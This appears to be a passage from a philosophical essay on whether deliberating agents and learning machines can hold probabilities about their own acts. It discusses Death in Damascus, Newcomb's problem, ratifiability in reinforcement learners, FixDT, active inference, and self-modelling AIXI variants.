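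Another of their machines does somewhat better, in that its behaviour comes to depend on what has worked. It emits particles towards a barrier and receives a reward when one comes back. Low-energy particles bounce off the barrier and high-energy ones pass over it. At first the machine emits both kinds equally often, but as it learns, it shifts almost entirely to low-energy ones. The chance of emitting a high-energy particle never falls quite to zero, because thermal noise keeps any physical actuator from being perfectly reliable. This is a fact about chances that would hold even if the machine had no beliefs, so it doesn't support the weak thesis, on which no option is certain or ruled out.

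Räz says that the first random outputs of projective simulation are not actions, because the designers set the probabilities and a random source selected the outputs. After training, the probabilities come from the program's history of success, and he is willing to call its outputs rudimentary actions. He does not extend this to a program with fixed correct responses or to one that always responds at random, since neither can learn. He grants that the trained program represents no reasons or intentions. His argument shows at most that learning can give a system some control over its behaviour, and a system can have control without deliberating. For example, a trained policy-gradient learner may respond very well to its surroundings in a single pass from input to probabilities.

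A more elaborate version of projective simulation can call up a remembered action without performing it, and check a tag that records whether the action recently earned a reward. Suppose it calls up the right response and the wrong one with probability 1/2 each, and may try once more if the first has a bad tag. It then performs the right response with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/4. The internal probability of 1/2 is the chance of calling up that response on a given try. With even this much reflection before an act, a probability inside the system may not equal the chance of the act, let alone the system's credence that it will perform it.

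A learner with a model of its environment can also search for good sequences of actions by simulating them, as *Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. This is deliberation in the relevant sense, since the learner compares options by their expected results and chooses one. To value a first action, it may need probabilities for its later actions, as the learner near the cliff did. It needs no probability for the first action itself, so long as the environment responds only to what the learner does and not to how likely it was to do it.

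## When action probabilities change what the acts are worth

Some environments respond to how likely an action was as well as to the action itself. People and programs predict what an agent will do and adjust accordingly, so the agent's tendency to do something can change what it gains by doing it. Spohn's argument that act probabilities are useless assumes that they don't affect how the agent's options compare, which may be false in these environments.

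Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought the best-known example into decision theory in the 1970s. In Death in Damascus, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he and Death are in the same city. Death has already picked a city by predicting what the man will do. In a variant with the cities swapped, the man starts in Aleppo and the trip to Damascus costs 1. Suppose survival is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and Death is in Aleppo with the same probability p that the man is. The two options are then worth

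EV(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p)

EV(Damascus) = 10p − 1

If the man is 90 per cent likely to stay, staying is worth 1 and leaving is worth 8, so he should leave. If he is 20 per cent likely to stay, staying is worth 8 and leaving is worth 1, so he should stay. The two options are equally good only if he is 55 per cent likely to stay, when each is worth 4.5.

### Deliberation that shifts its own probabilities

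Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process over time in which the agent holds provisional probabilities for its own acts. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes this process as a feedback loop. The agent's current leaning is evidence about the state of the world, for instance about where Death is. That evidence changes the expected values of the acts, and the new values are evidence about what the agent will choose. The agent then adjusts its act probabilities, and the cycle repeats. At each step the agent raises the probability of whichever act currently has the higher expected value, and it stops when the values are equal. Huttegger calls this rule Skyrms's law of motion.

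*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives an exact rule of this kind. Each act's new probability is its current probability times its expected value, divided by the average expected value of all the acts, weighted by their current probabilities. The rule works only when the values are positive. If the man starts out 90 per cent likely to stay in Aleppo, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, so the new probability of staying is 0.9 × 1/1.7, or 0.529. Further rounds bring it to 0.55.

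| Round | Probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 4.71 | 4.29 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 4.48 | 4.52 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

*Dicing with death* reaches a similar result for a version in which the two cities are equally attractive. The more an agent inclines towards one city, the better the other looks, so his deliberation can settle only when he is equally inclined towards both.

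Joyce uses the model to answer a well-known objection to causal decision theory, which tells agents to rank acts by what they are likely to cause. In Andy Egan's example Murder Lesion, you have a gun aimed at a bad king. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and doing nothing 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they would miss. The lesion also makes people more likely to shoot. Of those who have it, 70 per cent shoot, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. You think there is a 30 per cent chance that you have the lesion. Shooting is then worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, and Egan concludes that causal decision theory recommends it. He thinks this is the wrong answer, because anyone who decides to shoot probably has the lesion.

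Joyce replies that the calculation stopped too early. You get the figure of 4 if you are only 28 per cent confident that you will shoot. Noticing that you prefer shooting gives you evidence that you are more likely to shoot, and so more likely to have the lesion. Joyce thinks an agent should act on its expected values only after it has taken in all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, including evidence from its own inclinations. In Murder Lesion, this process ends when your credence in having the lesion reaches 0.5. Shooting is then worth 0, the same as refraining, so you may do either.

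How likely you are to shoot at that point depends on which of your other beliefs you hold fixed. If you keep the figures for how often people with and without the lesion shoot, the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. If you keep your beliefs about what shooting would indicate, it is 0.6. Joyce prefers 0.4, which treats your choice as partly an effect of the lesion, but he admits he has no principled argument against 0.6. This matters for the no-act-credence thesis because two agents with the same evidence can finish deliberating with different probabilities for the same act. The difference here comes from how free each agent takes its choice to be, whereas ordinary credences can differ because people start with different assumptions.

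Joyce gives these probabilities two meanings. During deliberation they are predictions of future behaviour, based on the assumptions that an agent's present motives indicate its final motives and that it will probably do what it is most motivated to do. After deliberation they measure the strength of the agent's motives. The man in Aleppo would then believe that people with his motives stay 55 per cent of the time, but he need not believe that his own chance of staying is 55 per cent.

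That leaves it unclear what the agent does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that a theory of this type connects an agent's beliefs and desires with its beliefs about its acts, whereas he wants decision theory to tell us how to build an ideal agent. One could add that the agent acts once it is certain what it will do, but in Death in Damascus it never becomes certain. This is a serious gap in a theory of choice, though an engineer can easily fill it by having the machine choose its act at random, using the final probabilities.

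### Newcomb's problem and knowledge of one's own motives

Act probabilities matter in a different way in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the contents are already fixed and taking both always yields $1,000 more. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. If the million is there with probability 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, it recommends one-boxing, which is worth $900,000, over two-boxing, which is worth $101,000.

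Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey thought that evidential decision theory would also recommend two boxes to an agent that knew itself well. The predictor must rely on something that affects the agent's choice through its beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows those beliefs and desires, its act gives it no further evidence about the box. One-boxing looks better only while the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, because 0.001 of a million dollars equals the $1,000 in the transparent box.

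Skyrms found that deliberation could stop before it reached that conclusion. He assumed that the difference between the conditional probabilities shrinks as the agent becomes certain of its act. An agent that leans towards one-boxing therefore grows surer of it until the difference falls to 0.001. The two acts are then worth the same and deliberation stops, with the agent nearly certain to take one box.

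Huttegger sees no reason for the agent to stop thinking just because its options are tied. If the act is still evidence about the box, the agent has more to learn about its own motives. He therefore lets the conditional probabilities converge regardless of how certain the agent is about its act. Their difference then falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better act, and its probability climbs to 1. This holds for almost any starting point, provided self-examination eventually uncovers everything the act could reveal.

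Huttegger acknowledges that the predictor may know something about how the agent chooses that the agent can't discover by reflection. Such an agent believes that hidden factors affect its choice, and Huttegger says that it does not see itself as acting with integrity, by which he means acting purely on its own credences, values and decision rule. His model bears on the no-act-credence thesis only indirectly, because he assumes without argument that agents may assign probabilities to their acts. But it does describe a use for those probabilities. The agent learns about the box by watching its own inclinations, so by the end of deliberation its act gives it no further evidence about the box. Ramsey thought that every deliberator was in this position from the start.

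### Learners in environments that respond to their policies

A learning machine can face a problem with the structure of Death in Damascus without reflecting on anything. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) begins with a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which. The careful days might turn out better, because the car has fewer accidents and loses little time. But if many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, other drivers will cut in front of them, which makes careful driving worth less.

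Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as an environment in which rewards and later states can depend on the learner's policy as well as on its state and action. They study learners that choose actions by their estimated values, such as softmax and epsilon-greedy learners. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the learner takes one box with probability q, one-boxing is worth 10q on average and two-boxing is worth 10q + 5. Always taking one box earns 10 per round, and always taking two earns 5. But two-boxing is worth 5 more at every value of q, so the learner shifts towards it and ends up with the worse policy.

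The main theorem generalises this result. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable one. They assume that the learner becomes greedy over time, meaning that it almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value. They also assume that its estimates become accurate if its policy stops changing. Suppose the policy settled while still using an action that was worse than some alternative. The learner's estimates would become accurate and rank the alternative higher, so it would drop the worse action, which contradicts the assumption that the policy had settled.

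The idea of ratifiability comes from philosophy, where decision theorists have argued over whether a rational choice must still look best once one supposes one has made it. They have also argued over how to separate a decision from the act that carries it out. The separation is clear in a learning machine, where Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act.

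Always taking two boxes is the only ratifiable policy in their version of Newcomb's problem. If a learner could stop exploring, it might also settle on one box, because it would never find out that taking two pays more. Some problems have several ratifiable policies. Suppose two players with the same policy each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b* and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, even though each player gets half as much from *b*. Choosing *a* with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, because the two actions are then equally good.

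Death in Damascus has one ratifiable policy. With a travel cost of 1, that policy is to stay in Aleppo with probability 0.55. If a value learner plays repeatedly and is 90 per cent likely to stay, it receives an average of 1 when it stays and 8 when it leaves. Its estimate for Aleppo falls, its estimate for Damascus rises, and it becomes less likely to stay. Skyrms's deliberator goes through the same steps in thought, but the learner needs many rounds of play and does not represent that anyone is predicting it.

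### When learning never settles

At least one ratifiable policy exists whenever outcomes change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. An epsilon-greedy learner stays in Aleppo with a probability close to either 0 or 1, so it can't stay with probability 0.55. Whichever city it favours soon becomes the worse one, and Bell and colleagues show that its policy never settles.

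The share of time the learner spends in each city might still settle. Another theorem in the same paper limits when this can happen as exploration dies away. If two actions both keep a positive share, always taking one must be as good as always taking the other. Without a travel cost, always staying and always leaving both earn 0, which meets this condition. With a cost of 1, always staying earns 0 and always leaving earns −1, so the two shares can't both settle at positive values.

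A softmax learner can mix its actions in any proportion. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0, so the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They lowered the temperature over the rounds and ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each cooling speed. The learner reliably found the ratifiable policy when the cooling was slow enough, but often failed to find it when the cooling was too fast.

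Slow cooling does not always make a learner's policy settle. Bell and colleagues constructed an example with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. Near that policy, a softmax learner's experience tends to push its policy further away. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never settles as the temperature falls towards zero.

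A more natural case is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Playing each move a third of the time is ratifiable but loses an average of 3 per round. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw. But a learner that mostly plays rock learns that paper beats it, switches to paper, and then learns that scissors beats paper. In the experiments, epsilon-greedy learners repeated this cycle, taking longer and longer to complete it. Softmax learners did not appear to settle either, although Bell and colleagues have no proof that they never do.

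In all these cases the probability of an action affects what the action is worth, but the learner doesn't have to represent that probability as a fact about itself. Someone who knew the set-up could work out the probability from the learner's estimates. If staying in Aleppo has an estimated value of 4.5, the chance of staying must be 0.55. The learner never draws this inference. It responds to rewards from an environment that responds to its policy. So if Spohn meant the chance of an act, he was wrong to think that an act's probability can never bear on the choice. He could still be right about credences, since these learners choose without having any credences about their acts.

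An agent that lacks credences about its own acts can do worse as a result, as the learner that ends up with two boxes shows. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent can do well on average across many such environments only if it reflects on itself, because doing well usually requires attending to whatever the environment is responding to. They propose to measure self-reflection by testing agents in a large set of these environments. This is a good argument that self-knowledge is useful, but an agent might know its own policy without holding a credence about the act it is choosing.

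### Choosing the policy as a whole

An agent that knows how the environment responds to policies can compare the policies directly. In Death in Damascus with a travel cost, a policy of staying with probability p is worth

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p)(10p − 1) = −20p² + 21p − 1

This is highest at p = 0.525, where it equals 4.5125. The ratifiable policy of 0.55 is worth 4.5. The gap is small, but the two ways of deciding lead to different policies. At 0.525, staying is worth 4.75 and leaving is worth 4.25, so an agent that compared acts would want to stay more often. An agent that compares policies would not, because staying more often would also bring Death to Aleppo more often.

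Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that chooses this way. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents that can't assign a sensible probability to every hypothesis. When such an agent has no basis for weighting its hypotheses, it judges each policy by the worst result that any of those hypotheses allows. Aryal and colleagues' agent scores a list of candidate policies, picks the one with the best score and draws an action from it.

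Aryal and colleagues tested the method on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy with an accuracy α between 0.5, which is guessing, and 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p from 0 to 1 adds 10(2α − 1) to the expected contents of the opaque box and gives up the $1 in the other, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. With an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. The agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at the 0.55 threshold and earned the best possible reward at each level of accuracy. Aryal and colleagues report that the method also finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and in the coordination game, including those that require randomising.

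These results show less about learning than the paper's title might suggest. In the Newcomb experiments, the agent had the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Its success there seems to come from scoring whole policies, since worst-case reasoning adds little when the agent already knows how the environment works. The experiments do show that an agent can handle a predictor without holding any opinion about its own future actions. The agent calculates what would follow if its policy were p, for many values of p, and chooses the probability of the action. Levi and Spohn allow conditional judgements of this kind.

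### Motors that obey predictions

The essay *FixDT* describes an agent that chooses only what to believe, which seems to reverse the thesis completely. The name, short for fixed-point decision theory, comes from Scott Garrabrant. The theory started from self-fulfilling beliefs, such as a belief in magic that works only for those who believe in it. If an agent wants the magic to work and believing would make it work, believing seems reasonable.

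The agent starts with a function rather than a fixed probability for each event. The function maps each set of probabilities the agent might adopt to the probabilities that would then be correct. Its output for a self-fulfilling event depends on what the agent believes, while its output for an ordinary event such as rain does not. The agent must adopt a fixed point, which is a set of probabilities that the function returns unchanged, so that adopting them does not make them wrong. Among the fixed points, it must choose the one with the highest expected value.

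Some functions have no fixed point, such as the one given by the sentence "the agent's probability for this sentence is below one half". If the agent's probability is below one half, the sentence is true and its probability should be 1. Otherwise the sentence is false and its probability should be 0. *FixDT* avoids such cases by allowing only continuous functions, which have at least one fixed point under a mild further condition on the probabilities.

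The theory needs no separate rule for actions, because a robot's actions are the events that respond to its probabilities. An engineer can connect a robot's motor to the robot's belief about the motor, so that the motor turns on when the robot confidently predicts that it will. If "on" and "off" are both fixed points, the robot acts by choosing which one to believe.

The robot runs into trouble when it has to learn which events those are. Suppose the motor turns on with whatever probability the robot assigns to its turning on, so every probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. The robot gives equal weight to this correct hypothesis and to a false one, on which the true probability is always half of what the robot believes. If the robot considers a probability of 1, the correct hypothesis gives 1 and the false one gives 0.5. These average to 0.75, so 1 is not a fixed point of its combined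 beliefs. The only fixed point is 0, so the robot predicts that the motor will stay off, and it does. This outcome fits both hypotheses equally well, so the false one loses no weight and the robot never discovers that it could have turned the motor on.

Whether a fixed point is learnable depends on what happens near it. Suppose a motor exaggerates the robot's beliefs, so that a belief of 0.6 makes it turn on with probability 0.79 and a belief of 0.79 makes it turn on with probability 0.92. Beliefs then move away from the fixed point at 0.5 and towards those at 0 and 1. If the robot's belief is close to 1, the motor turns on even more often than predicted, so hypotheses that push the belief upwards gain weight. A motor that softens the robot's beliefs has the opposite effect. A belief of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.76, and a belief of 0.76 gives about 0.57, so beliefs near 1 turn out to be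 too high and the robot learns to drift towards 0.5. The points 0 and 1 are still fixed for this motor, but experience drives the robot away from both. Similarly, the softmax learner in the Repellor Problem has an equilibrium that it can't reach.

*FixDT* describes this as a serious disappointment, since the attracting points may be terrible and the repelling ones excellent. A review posted with the essay is more hopeful, and gives the example of an agent that watches two systems without knowing which is which. One follows the agent's beliefs about it, and the other is a fair coin. If the first system exaggerates those beliefs, the agent can learn from experience which system it controls and then steer it. The reviewer sees nothing wrong with limiting the agent to attracting points. That seems right for a robot whose motors the engineers can design, but it doesn't help when other people's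 reactions determine which points attract.

The essay's example of such reactions is a news network that forecasts bank runs. Its forecasts can cause or prevent runs, and slightly more runs happen each week than it forecasts. Honest reporters keep raising their figures to match, so the number of runs grows. The executives could ask the reporters to forecast 10 per cent fewer runs than they expect. But the reports would no longer be honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed the bias could correct for it.

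### Active inference

Active inference, an approach from neuroscience, builds such a bias into the agent. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that models the world with two probability distributions, one over what would happen if it took a given course of action and one over what it prefers to happen. The agent scores each course of action by its expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes differ from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. A lower score makes a course of action more probable.

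Suppose a heating system prefers the room to be warm with probability 0.9. It predicts a warm room with probability 0.8 if it turns the heating on and 0.2 if it leaves the heating off. When there is no ambiguity, the standard formula for the divergence between two distributions gives scores of 0.04 for on and 1.36 for off. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(−score), so on gets 0.79 and off gets 0.21. This is the softmax formula again, with the negative score in place of estimated value.

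In the procedure that Da Costa and colleagues give, the probabilities rank the actions and the agent executes the most probable one. The heating therefore comes on every time, so 0.79 would be a poor forecast. This counts against reading 0.79 as the system's belief about what it will do, although the theory treats planning as a kind of inference. Da Costa and colleagues also suggest using the probabilities to model behavioural data, in which case the scientist makes the forecast.

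Belief and movement are more closely linked in designs where the motors carry out what the agent predicts it will do. *FixDT* considers adapting this idea so that the motor shifts the robot's probabilities towards success before acting on them, which would leave only the best actions as fixed points. The robot could then learn those actions. But the motor would need information about which outcomes are better, and with that information it could make the decision itself. The essay calls this "actuator decision theory". The objection is strong, because if the motor does the choosing, the robot's prediction is only one input to the choice.

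### Self-fulfilling beliefs and partial intentions

In *FixDT* an agent decides by choosing what to believe, and Joyce defends a similar view of human agents. As Liu and Price report, he holds that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling. An agent that becomes sure it will decide on an act thereby decides on it. Following David Velleman, he says this gives agents a kind of epistemic freedom. They may believe either that they will do something or that they won't, because whichever belief they adopt will bring about the evidence for it. Joyce concedes that act probabilities play no part in justifying a choice, but he thinks we need them to explain how deliberation causes an action.

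Liu and Price think Joyce's view differs from Levi's mainly in wording. People ordinarily call a state a belief if it is supposed to fit the facts, and an intention if the facts are supposed to come to fit it. Joyce's probabilities rise and fall with how attractive the act is, and he says that a deliberating agent may ignore earlier evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price would call such states partial intentions, and Levi never denied that people form intentions while they deliberate. On this reading, Joyce and Levi agree that deliberation displaces the ordinary, evidence-based way of finding out what one will do.

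Their diagnosis fits the *FixDT* robot well. The robot's final probabilities must be accurate, which makes them look like beliefs. But each fixed point would be accurate if adopted, so the robot can't choose between them on the evidence and chooses by expected value instead. Before it chooses, it has information only about what would be true if it held one belief or another. It acquires a definite probability for its act at the moment it chooses. The robot therefore satisfies the no-act-credence thesis, even though it appeared to reverse it.

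Environments that respond to the agent's policy are harder for Liu and Price to accommodate. The agreement they find includes Joyce's remark that it is always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". Joyce said there was no danger of this fallacy as long as an act's probability does not enter into the expected value of that act or any other. In Death in Damascus, each act's probability enters into the expected value of both acts. "I am likely to stay in Aleppo, so I should leave" is sound reasoning for a man whose inclinations Death can predict. Joyce's 2009 account allows this reasoning because it counts evidence about one's likely acts as relevant whenever it bears on what those acts would cause.

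Liu and Price suggest a partial reply. They discuss someone who does something because he predicted it and wants to prove himself right. His reason, they say, is his belief that he made the prediction, not the prediction itself. Similarly, the man in Aleppo could treat his leaning as a psychological fact that Death has detected. He needs a belief about how strong the leaning is, which is a belief about his present state of mind.

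The table of his deliberation gives this reply some support. He starts at 0.9 for staying, when leaving looks far better. If he understands his situation at all, he should expect that figure to fall, so it can't be his best forecast of what he will do. Joyce's assumption that present motives indicate final ones therefore fails here. The early figures look like provisional intentions that he tries out and revises. His leaning and his forecast coincide only at 0.55, when he has finished comparing the options. If he could foresee the whole process, he would hold 0.55 from the start and have nothing to deliberate about.

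But this reply makes it hard to explain how the man can value his options. To value either one, he needs a credence that Death is in Aleppo, and he thinks Death is as likely to be there as he is. By Spohn's own argument about connected propositions, a credence about Death's location then fixes a credence about the man's act. If he may not have a credence about his act, he may not have one about Death's location either, and he can't calculate the expected values in the ordinary way. He could estimate Death's location from his current leaning, but the leaning would then function much like a credence.

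Defenders of the thesis can avoid the problem by treating policies as the agent's options, as Aryal and colleagues do. The agent then needs no credence about its act and only has to calculate what each policy would bring. This works for an agent built to compare policies, but it would misdescribe one that compares acts while taking its own act probabilities as given. In Death in Damascus, the agent that compares policies stays in Aleppo with probability 0.525, while the one that compares acts settles, if it settles at all, on 0.55.

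## Agents that model themselves as part of the world they predict

Some variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent, assign an explicit probability to each of their own acts and revise it as they observe what they do. Hutter proposed AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) as a general model of an intelligent agent. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate, and shorter programs start with more weight. Each percept shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it well. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best actions later. No real computer could do this calculation, but *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009)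 presents AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate.

AIXI has no credences about its own acts. Each of its hypotheses takes an action as given and predicts the next percept. Spohn thought only decision models of this type were adequate. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe that the game is simulating her. A real machine's computations, however, take place inside the world it acts on.

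### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps AIXI's environment model and adds a self-model. The self-model is a weighted mixture of policies that the agent might be running, and each act shifts weight towards the policies that made it likely. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a policy that goes left with probability 0.9 and one that goes left with probability 0.5. Its credence that it will go left is 0.7. After it goes left once, the credence rises to 0.76, even if the move brought no reward. A policy-gradient learner's probability of going left would not change after an unrewarded move, so Self-AIXI does better on the first test for an act credence.

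Self-AIXI uses its self-model to avoid planning. At every step, AIXI searches through all its possible future actions, whereas Self-AIXI compares only the actions available now. It values each one on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as the self-model predicts, and takes the one with the highest value.

For example, suppose a robot can do a routine job worth 7 or start a repair. A finished repair is worth 10 and an abandoned one is worth nothing. The robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its policy. On one, it is persistent, and both starts and finishes repairs with probability 0.9. On the other, it is fickle, and both probabilities are 0.3. Starting a repair would be evidence of persistence, raising the credence in that hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75. On the supposition that it starts, the robot therefore expects to finish with probability

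0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75

and the repair is worth 7.5. The robot should start it. Had it ignored the evidence that starting would provide, it would have put the chance of finishing at 0.6 and chosen the routine job.

The robot's credences about its own acts help determine an expected value here, but they concern a later act, conditional on its performing the present one. Levi allows credences about later acts and conditional credences. The robot never multiplies anything by its credence that it will start the repair.

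Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two conditions. The first is that the mixture includes the agent's actual policy. The second, called being sensible off-policy, limits how much worse the self-model's forecasts may become after actions that the agent would not normally take. They conjectured that the second condition would hold except in exotic cases. Performance improves as the self-model gradually learns that the agent always chooses the best action by looking one step ahead. Once the forecast includes that improvement, looking one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on. They also tested a practical approximation of Self-AIXI against one of AIXI, and it did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

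Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, disproved the conjecture. They showed that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead can permanently fall short of the best policy, even if its mixture contains the truth. Their proof uses beliefs that the agent never corrects because it never takes the actions that would test them.

The robot shows how a mistaken credence about one's own later acts can do lasting harm. If the routine job is worth 8, the robot declines the repair. Declining is evidence that it is fickle, so the next time it considers a repair, it expects to finish with probability only 0.48. But it would always finish a repair it had started, because finishing would then be worth 10 and giving up would be worth 0. The robot never starts one, so it doesn't learn this.

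*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. That seems right about plans for next year, but it leaves open whether people are also uncertain about the act they are choosing now.

### One model for acts and percepts

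Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. An act changes only its beliefs about its policy, and a percept changes only its beliefs about the environment. The embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues do not have this separation, because each of their hypotheses is a whole universe that generates the agent's acts as well as its percepts.

The agent averages the predictions of these universes, weighted by how credible it finds them. The combined prediction, ρ, has two parts. The self-model ρ(a | h) is the probability that the agent will take action a after the history h. The environment model ρ(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after that history and action. When the agent acts, it updates its weight w for each universe λ:

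w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

After acting, the agent gives more weight to any universe that made the act more likely than the agent had expected. It then updates again on the percept. Because each universe includes both the agent and its surroundings, an act can change what the agent believes about other people and machines.

To choose, the agent removes the self-model and puts a policy π in its place. The probability of a possible future is then

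ρ^π = Π π(a | h) · ρ(e | h, a)

where the product runs over the steps of that future. The agent looks for the policy that gives the highest expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this calculation ignores the self-model altogether. Levi would approve of the rule, since the agent has a credence about its act and sets it aside in order to decide.

The act still counts as evidence in the environment model. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out what this means for agents that act repeatedly. Their agent's model includes a hidden state s that can affect both its acts and its percepts. When an evidential agent considers an action a, it uses P(s | a), its credence in the state given the action. A causal agent uses P(s), since the action can't affect the state.

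In one of their examples, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is pleasant but suggests that the agent is infected. The evidential agent declines, and the causal agent pets the kitten.

When acts come in sequence, the evidential rule has two versions. Suppose the agent will walk home today and plans to pet the kitten tomorrow. To predict today's percept, an action-evidential agent uses only the walk as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also uses its plan to pet the kitten. Everitt and colleagues found only one natural version of the causal rule. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the action-evidential rule, partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because it suits today's large prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities.

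### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting brings 1 more than cooperating whatever the twin does, so classical game theory recommends it. But if the twin is sure to make the same choice, cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1.

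Suppose the agent is fairly sure, but not certain, that the two will act alike. It considers four possible worlds. In the table, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, and the agent's own act comes first.

| Beliefs | CC | CD | DC | DD | Credence in cooperating | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
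| Reweighted by own act | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.855 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Both players less cooperative | 0.0405 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.9405 | 0.05 | 1.62 | 1.02 |

With the original beliefs, the values are

V(C) = (0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 0) / 0.5 = 1.8

V(D) = (0.05 × 3 + 0.45 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.2

so the agent cooperates. In the second row, the agent has become much less confident that it will cooperate, but the proportions within each act are unchanged. The worlds in which it cooperates have a tenth of their former weight, and so does their total, by which the agent divides. The value of cooperating is therefore still 1.8. The act credence cancels out, as Levi and Spohn would expect.

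In practice, evidence about the agent's own act is often also evidence about the twin. The original beliefs could come from a credence of 0.8 that the twin will do what the agent does, and 0.2 that it will choose independently with even chances. If the agent then learns that players of its type cooperate only 5 per cent of the time, it should expect less cooperation from an independent twin, which gives the third row. Both values fall by 0.18. The second and third rows have the same act credence but different values, so the fall must come from the agent's beliefs about what the twin will do given each act.

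The cancelling depends on the evidential rule. A causal agent uses its overall credence that the twin will cooperate, which is 0.5 in the first row and 0.14 in the second. The reweighting therefore lowers its value for cooperating from 1.0 to 0.28 and its value for defecting from 2.0 to 1.28. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so the choice doesn't change. In Death in Damascus, however, the same dependence on act credences can reverse the ranking. The strong thesis therefore suits this evidential agent better than the causal one, at least for the choice it is making now.

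An agent can also reach the same decision without any self-model. Meulemans and colleagues describe a repeated version in which each player cares only about the current round. A player starts with some credence that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same pool. It cooperates once this credence exceeds one half. Suppose the credence starts at 0.3 and that, against a player who defects, a policy from the pool defects in the first round with probability 0.5 and in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.4. The credence rises to 0.46 after one round of mutual defection and 0.52 after two, so both players cooperate from the third round on.

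Meulemans and colleagues then replace the self-model with a hypothesis that the environment copies whatever the agent does. If this hypothesis also starts at 0.3, the agent starts cooperating in the same round as before. The hypothesis is wrong about causation, since the agent's act doesn't make the other player cooperate, but this mistake doesn't change how the agent plays.

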